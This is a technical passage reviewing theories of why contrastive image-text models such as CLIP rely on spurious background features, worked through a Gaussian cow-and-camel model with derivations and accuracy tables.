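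$$\Phi\left(\frac{2(1-q)}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+(2q-1)^2\sigma_s^2}}\right)$$

As $q$ approaches 1, the fraction inside $\Phi$ approaches zero. Xue and colleagues treat the whole expression as approaching zero, but $\Phi(0)$ is 1/2, so minority accuracy approaches 50%. For $\sigma_c = 1$, accuracy on the other examples is $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%, so overall accuracy in the shifted test approaches 74%.

Xue and colleagues write that SupCon makes the problem of spurious correlations worse, but its corrected figures are better than the bounds for ordinary supervised learning in this model, which are 33.3% on minority examples and 66.7% in the shifted test. The corrected figures equal those for image-text learning with captions that contain only labels, because both methods give the animal and the ground equal weight.

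SupCon discards useful information, as Xue and colleagues argue. Once the encoder has added the two features together, no linear classifier can separate them. Even a linear classifier trained on labelled images from the shifted distribution could not exceed 74% accuracy, whereas the original features allow 84%.

Theorem F.2 shows a similar loss in the second data model, where trees are usually green. If the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core feature, the encoder places green trees at 5 and bare trees at −3, up to a common factor. It places the partner class at −5 when greenness has its usual sign for that class and at 3 when it has the opposite sign. No single cut-off separates the two classes, so at most three of the four groups can be classified correctly, which limits accuracy to 75%. A classifier trained on the usual combinations of class and greenness gets 50%.

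### Image-only learning in the Gaussian model

Xue and colleagues argue, without a formal theorem, that ordinary image-only contrastive learning produces a representation much like CLIP's. They think it is less robust because it has no prompts, so a classifier has to be trained on its output. The linearised loss makes it possible to check this argument.

If two copies of an image keep both features and have independent noise, their cross-covariance matrix is the same $C$ as for images with full captions. The simplest classifier, called the mean classifier, compares a new image's representation with the average representation of each class. For $\sigma_c = 1$ and $q$ close to 1, the class average is $(1, 1)$, so the weights are $(3, 2)$, the same as for the prompt that contained some grass. The table compares the mean classifier with the other methods, taking $\sigma_s$ close to 0. The last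 row assumes one minority example in 2,001.

| Training and classifier | Weights (animal, ground) | Minority examples | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text, full captions, prompt without grass | (2, 1) | 69.1% | 81.2% |
| Image-only, mean classifier | (3, 2) | 63.1% | 79.1% |
| SupCon | (1, 1) | 50.0% | 73.9% |
| Image-only, best classifier for the training labels | (2, 7.6) | 0.3% | 50.1% |

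In this model, full captions therefore add 6 points on minority examples compared with the mean classifier. The whole difference comes from the prompt, which can name a cow without including grass. An image-only model would also have the weights $(2, 1)$ if its class averages came from photographs with balanced backgrounds.

The last row supports the warning by Xue and colleagues about training a classifier on top of the encoder. The encoder has rescaled and mixed the features but removed neither, so a classifier with enough data and no penalty can undo those changes and rely on the ground again. Their experiment on Conceptual Captions fits this only loosely. CLIP's zero-shot classifier was more robust than supervised learning, SupCon and SimCLR, but those three had nearly identical trends. All the models started from CLIP's image encoder, so the image-only ones had already benefited from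 captions.

*Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) gives a bound for the mean classifier under distribution shift. It extends an older theory, in which pretraining and test data come from the same classes, by adding a term for the mismatch between them. In the cow example, a mismatch arises because the average cow photograph moves from $(1, 1)$ in training to $(1, 0)$ under shift. Such a general bound does not show which of the two features an encoder will emphasise.

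### How image-only learning can amplify the core feature

*Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) proves a more favourable result for image-only learning. The result assumes access to labelled images from the original distribution (the source) and unlabelled images from the shifted one (the target). Pretraining uses both sets without labels, and a linear classifier then learns from the source labels.

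In their model, the core feature indicates the class exactly, with values $\pm\gamma$, in both distributions. The spurious feature has $d_{\text{sp}}$ coordinates, each of which equals the label in the source but is independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{sp}}$ in the target. The alterations multiply every coordinate of an image by its own random number between 0 and 1, so they do not favour either feature.

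The Barlow Twins loss brings together the representations of two altered copies of an image, while requiring the representation to have the same variance in every direction. In its exact solution, the encoder keeps and rescales the directions that vary most between images relative to how much the alterations disturb them. The rescaling can amplify a weak feature, whereas the linearised loss gives strong features even more weight.

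Garg and colleagues prove that when $\sigma_{\text{sp}}$ is large enough, the encoder amplifies the core feature relative to the spurious one. The classifier's target accuracy is then higher than with supervised learning. It is still imperfect, because the encoder also keeps the spurious feature, which still helps predict the source labels.

The size of the gain depends on $\sigma_{\text{sp}}$. The paper's running example uses $\gamma = 0.5$, $d_{\text{sp}} = 20$ and $\sigma_{\text{sp}} = 1$. The accuracies below come from the paper's formulas, with the core signal spread evenly over its five coordinates as in the theorem. The second row changes only $\sigma_{\text{sp}}$.

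| Noise in the target's spurious feature, $\sigma_{\text{sp}}$ | Supervised | Contrastive, source images only | Contrastive, source and target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 62% |
| 3 | 51% | 58% | 77% |

Adding target images to pretraining makes the classifier less accurate at the lower noise level. At the higher level it makes the classifier considerably more accurate, as the theorem requires. With the linearised loss instead of Barlow Twins, accuracy at $\sigma_{\text{sp}} = 1$ would be 52%, no better than supervised learning. So, as with image-text learning, whether image-only learning amplifies the core feature depends on how the loss treats features of different strength.

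The encoder also learns a direction that a classifier trained on the source labels hardly uses. In the running example, this direction has about eight times as much weight on the core feature as on the spurious one, with opposite signs, so the two contributions nearly cancel in source images. Self-training, in which the classifier repeatedly labels the target images and trains on those labels, can make use of this direction. Garg and colleagues prove that under further conditions self-training almost eliminates the remaining errors.

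In their experiments on eight image datasets, supervised learning averaged 48.9% target accuracy, contrastive pretraining 62.4%, and contrastive pretraining plus self-training 67.6%. When they left target images out of the pretraining, the combined method's accuracy fell to about the level of contrastive learning alone. The gains depended partly on images from the test distribution, so they are hard to compare with CLIP's zero-shot results.

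### Nonlinear networks

More recent analyses follow nonlinear networks through training, and in them "spurious" does not always refer to a background. In *Contrastive Learning with Data Misalignment*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train an image encoder and a text encoder together, each with one layer of ReLU-type neurons. Every image contains a few of many possible features. In most training pairs, the caption may omit one of the image's features or mention an unrelated feature in connection with it. Their example is a car advertisement whose caption gives a price that the photograph does not show.

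Sun and colleagues prove that training on such captions produces neurons that respond to a mixture of features, and that zero-shot classification then fails. With sufficiently accurate captions, individual neurons respond to single features, which they call feature purity. The spurious connection here is between an image feature and the wrong words. In the linearised model, it would fill an entry of the cross-covariance matrix, just as the connection between grass and "cow" does. But here the caption is wrong, whereas "cow" is a correct caption for a photograph of a cow on grass. The shifted test slightly changes how features appear in the image, and does not break a correlation between a class and its background. Sun and colleagues also do not compare their model with an image-only one.

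Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, study a small transformer and features that occur with different frequencies. Rare features end up with weaker representations, and more neurons mix several features. The number of features that dominate a single neuron scales as

$$d^{\,1-(\varepsilon_{\min}/\varepsilon_{\max})^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest frequencies. Ignoring constants, 1,000 equally common features give one feature per neuron, but if the rarest is half as common as the most common, the figure is about 178. Temporarily switching off the neurons with the smallest weights during training strengthens the rare features.

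This model has no spurious feature, and its rare features differ from the minority examples in the cow photographs. A cow on sand is an unusual combination of two common features. An encoder could represent both features perfectly, and a classifier trained on its output could still use the sand to predict the label.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a nonlinear analysis with a true spurious feature, but for supervised learning. All inputs are +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two inputs differ, so neither predicts the label alone. A third input agrees with the label in almost all training examples. The label is harder to learn from the first two inputs than from the third, just as a cow is harder to recognise than grass.

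A two-layer ReLU network trained on these data learns the third input first, and its weight grows exponentially. The network soon classifies most examples confidently, so their loss then contributes little to learning the other two inputs. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy on minority examples tends to zero as the number of input dimensions grows, even with about as many training examples as the network would need without the shortcut. The proof requires the share of minority examples to shrink towards zero. For a constant share, their preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the core rule but also keeps the spurious feature.

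The linearised contrastive loss would also fail on these data if the captions were only labels. The first two inputs each have zero covariance with the label, so they would get no weight. If the captions described the two inputs separately, the loss would reward the image encoder for representing both, but a linear encoder still could not combine them into the label. These analyses do not prove whether a nonlinear encoder trained on such captions would learn the rule before it came to rely on the shortcut.

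## When captions omit or misstate what the image shows

In both data models of Xue and colleagues, more detailed captions make the classifier more robust. Omitting something from the captions can also help. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* that, under idealised conditions, the encoders ignore whatever the captions never mention. A model whose training captions never mentioned grass would then have to recognise cows without relying on grass. The proof allows cows and grass to be correlated, but it assumes that the image shows exactly what the caption reports, and the result can reverse when that assumption fails.

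### Omissions and errors

Cai and colleagues describe an image by a list of semantic variables, such as an object's shape, size and colour, plus details that no caption would report. Selection bias means that captions leave a variable out. For a photograph of a small red cup, the caption "a small cup" omits the colour. Perturbation bias means that captions sometimes give a variable the wrong value, as in "a small green cup".

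Every caption in the training set omits the same variables, so if one omits colour, they all do. Errors are random, so captions may get the colour right for one cup and wrong for the next.

### What the encoders recover

A hidden variable is identifiable if the observed data are enough to work out its value. When a nonlinear process turns hidden variables into images, the images alone are not enough, in general, to identify them. Pairs of images and captions provide more information, because whatever an image and its caption have in common must come from variables they share.

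Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, proved an earlier theorem of this kind. They distinguish content, which an image and its caption always share, from style, which may differ between the two, and from details that appear in only one. They showed that contrastive encoders recover the content as a block. The output determines all the content variables together, but no single output number has to correspond to one variable, such as shape or size.

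In their model, anything that appears only in the image is independent of the content. A background that captions never mention therefore cannot be correlated with the class, which rules out spurious features. Cai and colleagues instead let the variables that captions omit depend on the ones they describe.

Their theorem uses an idealised loss. Let $n$ be the number of variables that captions always report correctly. Each encoder outputs $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, and the loss is

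$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-g(t)\| \;-\; \tfrac12\big[H(f(x)) + H(g(t))\big]$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which reaches its maximum of zero when the outputs spread evenly over all possible values. The lowest possible loss is zero, and it requires every image to have the same output as its caption.

Two photographs that differ only in an omitted colour can have the same caption, so the image encoder must give them the same output and cannot depend on colour. If captions sometimes get the colour wrong, the same photograph can be captioned "red" or "green". The outputs for both captions must then match the photograph's output, so neither encoder can depend on colour. Any nonzero probability of error has this effect. The outputs can fill all $n$ dimensions evenly only if they use all $n$ of the remaining variables.

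Cai and colleagues weakened one part of the theorem in October 2026. Earlier versions stated that the encoders' output determines the value of every retained variable. The revision constructs encoders that reach the minimum but give the same output for several different combinations of values, so the theorem now guarantees only that the encoders can tell nearby values apart. The same construction is a counterexample to Daunhawer and colleagues' theorem. The construction does not affect the part that matters for spurious features, which is the proof that the encoders ignore omitted and misreported variables.

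The theorem also assumes continuous variables, unlimited training data, an output of exactly the right size and training that reaches the exact minimum. Its loss contains an entropy term, whereas a contrastive loss like CLIP's, with very large batches, has a term for average similarities instead. Cai and colleagues note that the two losses need not have the same minimiser.

### A background that is correlated with the class

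Suppose we ignore the input noise in the Gaussian model of cows and camels, and captions report the animal's appearance exactly but never mention the ground. The theorem allows the ground to be correlated with the animal, as long as the animal's appearance does not completely determine the ground. It covers only combinations that can occur in training, so there must be some chance of a cow on sand in the training data.

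The benefit of leaving the ground out of captions depends on the loss. Under the theorem, the image encoder's output depends only on the animal, so with $\sigma_c = 1$, accuracy on minority examples can reach the ceiling of 84.1%. With the linearised loss, the same captions give the "cow" prompt weights of $(2, 1)$ and an accuracy of 69.1%, as if they had described the ground too.

Even when a model's output does not depend on the ground, one can often guess the ground from it, because most cows stand on grass. In slides from November 2025, Cai and colleagues suggested omitting stereotypes from captions to "provably prevent the model from encoding them". In the 2026 revision, they warn that omitted attributes may remain predictable from the ones that captions describe. This correlation does not harm an animal classifier, because the same cow produces the same output on sand as on grass and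 so gets the same label.

The theorem does not show how strongly the loss favours the animal over the ground. Suppose that each is a single standard normal variable, that their correlation is $r$, and that captions report only the animal. An image encoder that uses the animal can reach a loss of zero. The best loss for one that uses only the ground, with a text encoder that simply reads off the animal, is

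$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\Big(\frac{1+r}{2}\Big)$$

This is 0.33 when the two are unrelated, 0.10 at $r = 0.9$ and 0.03 at $r = 0.99$. So an encoder that relies on the wrong feature is nearly as good when the correlation is strong. If grass is easier to detect than cows, training could plausibly end close to such an encoder.

### When the image does not settle the caption

The theorem also assumes that the image shows every described variable exactly. In the Gaussian model, an animal's appearance indicates its species correctly only 84% of the time, so the ground helps to predict the word "cow" even when captions give only the species.

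Encoders flexible enough to minimise CLIP's loss would then reproduce the most accurate classifier for the training distribution. With one minority example in 2,001, accuracy on minority examples would be 0.3% instead of 84.1%. Accuracy would be this low even though the captions still omit the ground, because the image no longer determines what the caption says. Photographs in which the cow is distant, blurred or half hidden are closer to this case than to the case the theorem covers.

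Wang and colleagues' ColoredCOCO experiment comes close to testing omission directly, since only some of the captions named the background colour. Accuracy under shift was higher without the colour word, as the theorem predicts, but it reached only 21.0% for the ViT-B/16 and 0.8% for the ResNet-50. Encoders that ignored the colour would have stayed close to their unshifted accuracy, which was above 95%.

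### Experiments with controlled captions

Cai and colleagues first tested the theorem on simulated data with ten semantic variables, using random invertible networks to generate the "images" and "captions". In one experiment, they kept six variables correct in the captions, added noise to two others 75% of the time and omitted the last two. After contrastive training, they used a small network to predict each variable from the image representation. The table gives $R^2$, the share of each variable's variance that this network predicted.

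| Treatment in the captions | Independent variables | Correlated variables |
|---|---|---|
| Reported correctly | 0.96–0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sometimes wrong | 0.00 and 0.01 | 0.68 and 0.57 |
| Omitted | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.64 and 0.64 |

The results for independent variables match the theorem closely. The results for correlated variables are ambiguous, because the predictor could recover an omitted variable from the reported ones. One could settle this by changing only the omitted variable and checking whether the representation changes.

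The same ambiguity affects an experiment with computer-rendered objects whose colour depended partly on their position. Colour became partly predictable when captions gave the position but not the colour. By construction, horizontal and vertical position together account for 80% of the variance in colour, so an encoder that ignored colour could still allow an $R^2$ of up to 0.8.

A simulation by Daunhawer and colleagues gives clearer evidence of a departure from the theory. In one condition, the content variables were correlated with one another, as were the style variables, but style was independent of content and so could not be inferred from it. The representation still predicted style with an average $R^2$ of 0.56. They attribute this to correlated content variables needing fewer dimensions, which leaves room for style.

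Spare capacity seems to matter less for variables that captions omit entirely. Daunhawer and colleagues also trained on rendered scenes whose captions always gave an object's shape and position, named its colour inconsistently and never mentioned the background colour. Larger encoders picked up the object's colour, partly because it depended on position, but encoders of every size mostly discarded the background colour. Cai and colleagues gave their encoders five dimensions for three reported variables, and when all variables were independent, the $R^2$ for omitted variables was at most 0.04. Leaving a feature out of captions therefore looks like a more dependable way to make an encoder discard it than occasionally misstating it, especially in a model like CLIP, whose representations have hundreds of dimensions.

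Cai and colleagues also used MPI3D-Complex, a set of 460,800 real photographs of objects such as cups and tennis balls. They wrote captions from templates, adding attributes one at a time: colour, shape, size, camera height and finally background colour. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, prediction of the reported attributes scored at least 0.8, while prediction of omitted or misreported ones scored 0.

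But the photographs contain every combination of attributes equally often, so the background was never a spurious feature. The errors were also far more frequent than in most real captions. Captions gave a random value for each affected attribute 90% of the time, so they named the right background colour about 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

Only the simulation measured accuracy under distribution shift. The label depended on the first five variables, and the shift made the values of the last two more extreme without changing their signs. Cai and colleagues report that leaving those two out of the captions helped the classifier generalise. But any correlation between them and the label kept its direction under this shift. A cow on sand is a harder test, because the background is associated with the wrong class.

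### Captions from the web

Cai and colleagues tested whether omission matters at scale by counting how often captions in LAION-400M mention 146 concepts, from animals to textures and emotions. On average, a term for photo editing, such as "sepia", appeared in about 0.01% of captions. They then used Flickr photographs to test two open CLIP models trained on that dataset. The models classified frequently mentioned groups of concepts, such as animals and objects, better than rarely mentioned ones, such as emotions and character traits.

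The slides described selection bias as a primary factor in the quality of representations. The revised paper makes a weaker claim, since "immoral" is also harder to see in a photograph than "dog". The text encoder could also explain part of the pattern. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) proves that, with the image features held fixed, all concepts that never appear in a caption get the same optimal text representation. A zero-shot classifier could not tell two such concepts apart even if the image encoder represented both perfectly. Poor zero-shot accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the image encoder has discarded a feature.

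Web captions also omit things inconsistently, so one may mention the grass behind a cow while another doesn't. Cai and colleagues leave random omission to future work. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, argue that because an image encoder has no access to the caption, it does best to focus on what captions usually mention. A background mentioned in a fifth of captions would then get some weight, though less than the animal. Inconsistent omission can also make retrieval less reliable. *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) reports that CLIP-style models may retrieve an image reliably with one accurate caption and poorly with another.

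### Choosing what to leave out

The argument for omission is compatible with the finding that richer captions help, if the extra detail describes the core feature. "A brown cow with short horns" describes the animal in more detail than "a cow on grass" and leaves out the ground. In the Gaussian model, describing the animal exactly improves robustness under both theories, but they differ on whether omitting the ground also helps.

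Choosing what to omit is harder when one class's background is another class's core feature. A caption writer who leaves out backgrounds would not mention the bare tree behind a wolf, but in the second data model of Xue and colleagues, such mentions link the word "tree" to the plant rather than to green leaves. Cai and colleagues avoid this conflict by assuming that captions either always or never omit a given variable.

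Leaving features out of captions also makes a model less useful for other tasks, since an encoder that ignores the ground cannot be used to find pictures of meadows. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend detailed captions for general-purpose models, and selective ones when the features that will shift are known. If they are known, another option is to balance the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues did by discarding portraits until all groups were the same size. Balancing requires a background label for every photograph, while deleting the word "grass" from the captions does not.

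## Zero-shot classification as prediction through text

Most of the theorems so far start from a training loss and work out which features it favours. In *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, Mehta and Harchaoui (2025) instead study how well a zero-shot classifier would do if training and prompting both worked perfectly. They treat zero-shot classification as two successive predictions, from the image to its text and from the text to the label. Their theory does not address spurious features, but applying it to the Gaussian model of cows and camels helps show when captions keep a classifier from relying on the grass.

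### From image to text to label

The theory involves three distributions: the images and captions used for pretraining, the labels and prompts that the user writes, and the images and labels in the test. For an image $x$, the ideal direct classifier would know the probability that a test image like $x$ shows a cow:

$$\eta_{\text{direct}}(x) = P_{\text{test}}(\text{cow}\mid x)$$

A zero-shot classifier has no labelled images, so it has to combine the other two distributions:

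$$g_{\text{prompt}}(t) = P_{\text{prompt}}(\text{cow}\mid t), \qquad \eta_{\text{text}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[g_{\text{prompt}}(t)\mid x\big]$$

The function $g_{\text{prompt}}$ gives the probability, based on the prompts, that a text $t$ belongs to the class "cow". The zero-shot prediction averages this probability over the captions that $x$ would have in the pretraining data. If 70% of those captions were about cows and 30% about camels, the prediction for "cow" would be 0.7.

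Mehta and Harchaoui describe two ways to learn this prediction. In the conditional-mean approach, a regression learns to predict functions of the caption from the image, and one then applies it to $g_{\text{prompt}}$. In the information-density approach, training estimates how much more often an image and a text occur together than they would if they were independent:

$$R(x,t) = \frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}$$

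The classifier then averages $R(x,t)$ over the prompts for each class. This is closer to how people use CLIP.

The two approaches agree when the prompts have the same distribution as the pretraining captions. Otherwise, the error bound for the information-density approach has an extra term, the $\chi^2$ divergence between prompts and captions. If the prompts resemble only 1% of the captions, that term is 99. This is a worst case, because the mismatch can do harm only if caption style is related to image content, for example if short, prompt-like captions tend to accompany particular kinds of image.

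### Residual dependence and prompt bias

Residual dependence measures how much the image still helps to predict the label for someone who already knows the caption. For a caption $t$ it is

$$I(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{p(x,y\mid t)}{p(x\mid t)\,p(y\mid t)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

where the average is over images and labels drawn independently of each other, given $t$. It is zero if the caption contains everything in the image that bears on the label, and with two classes it is at most 1. Prompt bias is the mean squared difference between $g_{\text{prompt}}(t)$ and the true probability of the class given the caption in the test distribution.

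For a single class, the main theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\eta_{\text{text}}-\eta_{\text{direct}})^2\big] \;\le\; 2\cdot\text{prompt bias} + 2\cdot\text{average residual dependence}$$

In the Gaussian model, suppose that captions describe the animal's appearance exactly but never mention the ground, that $\sigma_c = 1$, and that one training example in 2,001 is a minority example. On unshifted data, the ground almost determines the label, so residual dependence is close to its maximum of 1. The best direct classifier is 99.95% accurate on this data, while prediction through the text is only 84.1% accurate. In the shifted test, the ground carries no information about the label, so residual dependence is zero. Prediction through the text is still 84.1% accurate, which is the highest accuracy possible there. Omitting the ground from captions therefore lowers accuracy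 on unshifted data, but in this case it also makes the classifier robust to the shift.

### When the test images change

The theorem allows the mix of images to differ between pretraining and the test, but it assumes that any given image would have the same captions in both. This holds in the example above because the caption depends only on what the animal looks like.

The assumption fails if captions name only the species. In the training data, an ambiguous animal on sand is nearly always a camel, so its caption is nearly always "camel". In the shifted test, the same picture shows a cow about half the time. The assumption holds again if we imagine captions that follow the training pattern regardless of the true species, but the theorem's bound is then too loose to be useful. Prompt bias is about 0.25 and residual dependence about 0.55, which gives a bound of 1.6 on a squared error that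 cannot exceed 1. The actual error is about 0.39.

Mehta and Harchaoui also bound the error from learning on a finite sample of pretraining images and use two standard inequalities to extend that bound to test images. One inequality adds a multiple of the distance between the distributions of pretraining and test images. In the Gaussian model, this adds 2.7, which is again more than the largest possible error.

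The other inequality multiplies the error by the largest ratio between the two image densities. The published version inverts this ratio, putting training over test, which would make the factor about 2 in the Gaussian model. The proof requires test over training, which makes the factor about 1,000 because minority examples make up half of the test set and one in 2,001 of the training set. A model can therefore have a tiny average error on training images and still misclassify most cows on sand. In their conclusion, Mehta and Harchaoui leave the analysis of particular kinds of shift between pretraining and test data to future work.

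### Experiments with prompts

Their first experiment used simulated data with two classes, so they could vary residual dependence without changing how well the image predicts the label. As residual dependence approached zero, models trained with CLIP's loss became nearly as accurate as the direct classifier. So did models trained with VICReg, which aligns the two representations without contrasting mismatched pairs.

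One study of prompt bias used ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr captions. Its prompts were captions of other photographs from the same class, instead of templates such as "a photo of a cow". On three sets of 50 classes and with three open CLIP models, about 10 captions per class were enough to beat the 18 standard templates. Accuracy levelled off at about 100 captions per class, and the largest gain was almost 15 points.

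Prompts written by Llama 3, a language model, gave mixed results. On a dataset of textures, they raised top-5 accuracy (how often the true class is among the model's five best guesses) by nearly 20 points for two of the models. On a dataset of flowers, a single template ending in "a type of flower" often did better than the Llama 3 prompts.

Mehta and Harchaoui call real captions from the test distribution unbiased prompts, because these captions make prompt bias zero. But prompts are only unbiased for one distribution. Real captions of cow photographs presumably mention grass more often than sand, so they would be biased for a test in which cows stand on either. The experiments do not measure accuracy under such a shift. Xue and colleagues' prompts avoid this problem, but writing them requires knowing how the backgrounds will change.

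### The minimiser of the softmax loss

The ratio $R$ also appears in the exact solution for CLIP's loss. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, write the loss for an infinitely large batch. Let $s(x,t)$ be the similarity divided by the temperature. Apart from a constant, the half of the loss that matches an image to its caption is

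$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln\frac{e^{s(x,t)}}{\mathbb{E}_{t'}\,e^{s(x,t')}}\right]$$

where $t'$ is a random caption. To find the minimiser, define

$$q_s(t\mid x) = p(t)\,\frac{e^{s(x,t)}}{\mathbb{E}_{t'}\,e^{s(x,t')}}$$

For each image, this is a probability distribution over captions. Substituting it into the loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(t\mid x)\,\|\,q_s(t\mid x)\big)\Big] - I(x;t)$$

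The mutual information $I(x;t)$ does not depend on the encoders, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The minimum is therefore at

$$s(x,t) = \ln\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ can be anything, because adding the same number to all of an image's similarities does not change its softmax. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives this result for a one-directional loss. CLIP's loss also matches captions to images, and that half allows an extra term that depends only on the caption. The two halves can both be minimized only if the extra term is a constant, so the solution for the full loss is $\ln R(x,t)$ plus a constant.

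Real encoders can only approximate this solution. The review *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) describes a proof that inner products of $d$-dimensional vectors cannot exactly reproduce the table of log ratios if the table's rank is greater than $d+1$.

### A plain prompt can bring its usual background

With this similarity, a zero-shot classifier picks the class whose prompt has the largest value of $p(\text{prompt}\mid x)/p(\text{prompt})$. The ground affects the choice if it changes how likely the prompt is as a caption when the animal looks the same. This can happen even if the prompt does not mention the ground.

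One cause is an image that does not settle the species, as when a cow is blurred or half hidden. Suppose that captions name only the species and that 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels on sand, as in the 200 photographs, but that the animal's appearance $z$ follows the Gaussian model with $\sigma_c = 1$. For a photograph taken on sand, the score for "cow" minus the score for "camel" is

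$$2z - \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2z - 2.9$$

The classifier recognises a cow on sand only if $z$ is above 1.47, which is true of 32% of such images. It associates the word "cow" with grass because most of the photographs with that caption contained grass.

Another cause is that people may mention a background mainly when it is unusual. Suppose that captions mention the ground in 20% of typical scenes and 80% of unusual ones. Then 76 of the 95 cows on grass have the plain caption "cow", as does one of the five cows on sand. Grass now appears in 76 of the 77 images with the plain caption, instead of 19 out of 20, and accuracy on cows on sand falls from 32% to 12%. These percentages are invented, but the convention Kamath and colleagues describe, of leaving out what the reader does not need, would skew real captions in the same direction.

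In this model, prompts that mention both backgrounds solve the problem. Averaging the similarities for "a cow on grass" and "a cow on sand", and doing the same for camels, makes the ground contribute equally to both classes, so it cancels out. Accuracy on minority examples returns to 84.1%. This method requires enough training captions about cows on sand for the model to learn what that phrase refers to.

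*SAGE* (2025) also tries to reduce spurious bias through the prompt, by selecting among prompt templates. It motivates this with a proof that zero-shot classification can assign an image to the wrong class when that class's prompt is closely tied to a spurious attribute in the image.

### Guarantees for the training distribution

Uesaka and colleagues prove that a classifier built from prompts is close to the best possible one if the similarity reaches its optimum and two conditions hold. First, for any image, the probability of a class's prompts must be proportional to the probability of the class. Second, the choice among those prompts must not depend on the image. They argue that standard templates roughly satisfy both conditions. Captions that mention only unusual backgrounds would violate the first.

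Even if both conditions hold, "best possible" means best on the training distribution. In the Gaussian model, the best classifier on that distribution has 0.3% accuracy on minority examples, so proving that zero-shot classification comes close to it would prove that zero-shot classification relies on the grass.

The same limitation applies to *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI* (Oko, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It proves that encoders close to the minimum loss are approximately sufficient, meaning they keep nearly all the information that images and captions share. Such an encoder can still represent the ground, and must if the ground helps to predict the caption. Mehta and Harchaoui point out that this theory assumes ideal prompts and test data, with zero prompt bias and zero residual dependence. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via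 Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) extends the approach to image-only learning, where the error also depends on how the images are altered.

*Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* does include a term for shift, but its main bound does not cover new photographs of cows on sand, because the proof takes the class averages from the shifted distribution and the images to be classified from the pretraining distribution. The theorem also subtracts the largest possible effect of the shift instead of adding it. As printed, the bound on the error therefore falls as the possible shift grows, which contradicts the paper's discussion.

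### Least squares in place of the linearised loss

A second-order approximation of the softmax loss also contains a quadratic penalty, but not the same one as the linearised loss. For small similarities,

$$\ln \mathbb{E}\,e^{s} \approx \mathbb{E}\,s + \tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(s)$$

Suppose that each caption is a single number $t$ about the animal, that the image features are $u = (\text{animal}, \text{ground})$, and that the similarity is $s = (w\cdot u)\,t$. All these features average zero in the Gaussian model, so up to a constant the softmax loss is approximately

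$$-\,w^\top c + \tfrac{v}{2}\,w^\top\Sigma\,w$$

where $c$ contains the covariances of the two image features with the caption, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the image features, and $v$ is the variance of $t$. The minimum is at $w = \Sigma^{-1}c/v$. Up to scale, these are the weights of a least-squares prediction of the caption from the image, which is the conditional-mean approach restricted to linear functions.

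The approximation is rough, because the similarities at the minimum are not small. Still, this penalty comes from CLIP's loss, unlike the one in the linearised loss. Mehta and Harchaoui expand CLIP's loss in a similar way and describe the result as a covariance with a penalty on variance. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues use a version of the loss that leads to the same weights.

When the background has strength $\mu$, $\Sigma$ equals the cross-covariance matrix $C$ for full captions. If captions report the animal's appearance exactly, $c$ is the first column of $\Sigma$, so the weights are proportional to $(1, 0)$ regardless of the background's strength or its correlation with the class. With $\sigma_c=1$, accuracy is 84.1% on minority examples and on all others.

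If captions contain only the label, $c$ is $(1, \mu(2q-1))$ and the weights are proportional to

$$\big(\mu^2\,4q(1-q)+\sigma_s^2,\;\; \mu(2q-1)\,\sigma_c^2\big)$$

When $\sigma_c = 1$ and $\sigma_s$ is close to zero, the classifier recognises a cow on sand only if its animal value is above $(2q-1)/(4q(1-q))$. This threshold again does not depend on the strength $\mu$. With one minority example in 2,001, the threshold is about 500, so accuracy on minority examples is effectively zero. Even with 5% minority examples, the threshold is 4.7 and accuracy is about 0.01%.

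If captions report the individual animal's variation with probability $\pi$, the covariances and the least-squares weights are both weighted averages of their values in the two extreme cases. For $\sigma_c=1$ and $q$ close to 1, minority accuracy is $\Phi\big((2\pi-1)/\pi\big)$. The table compares this with the accuracy from the linearised loss at two background strengths and from the exact minimiser of the softmax loss.

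| Share of captions that report the animal's variation | Linearised, $\mu=1$ | Linearised, $\mu=2$ | Least squares, any $\mu$ | Exact softmax minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 57.9% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 63.1% | 4.8% | 50.0% | 0.3% |
| 75% | 66.6% | 9.9% | 74.8% | 0.3% |
| 100% | 69.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

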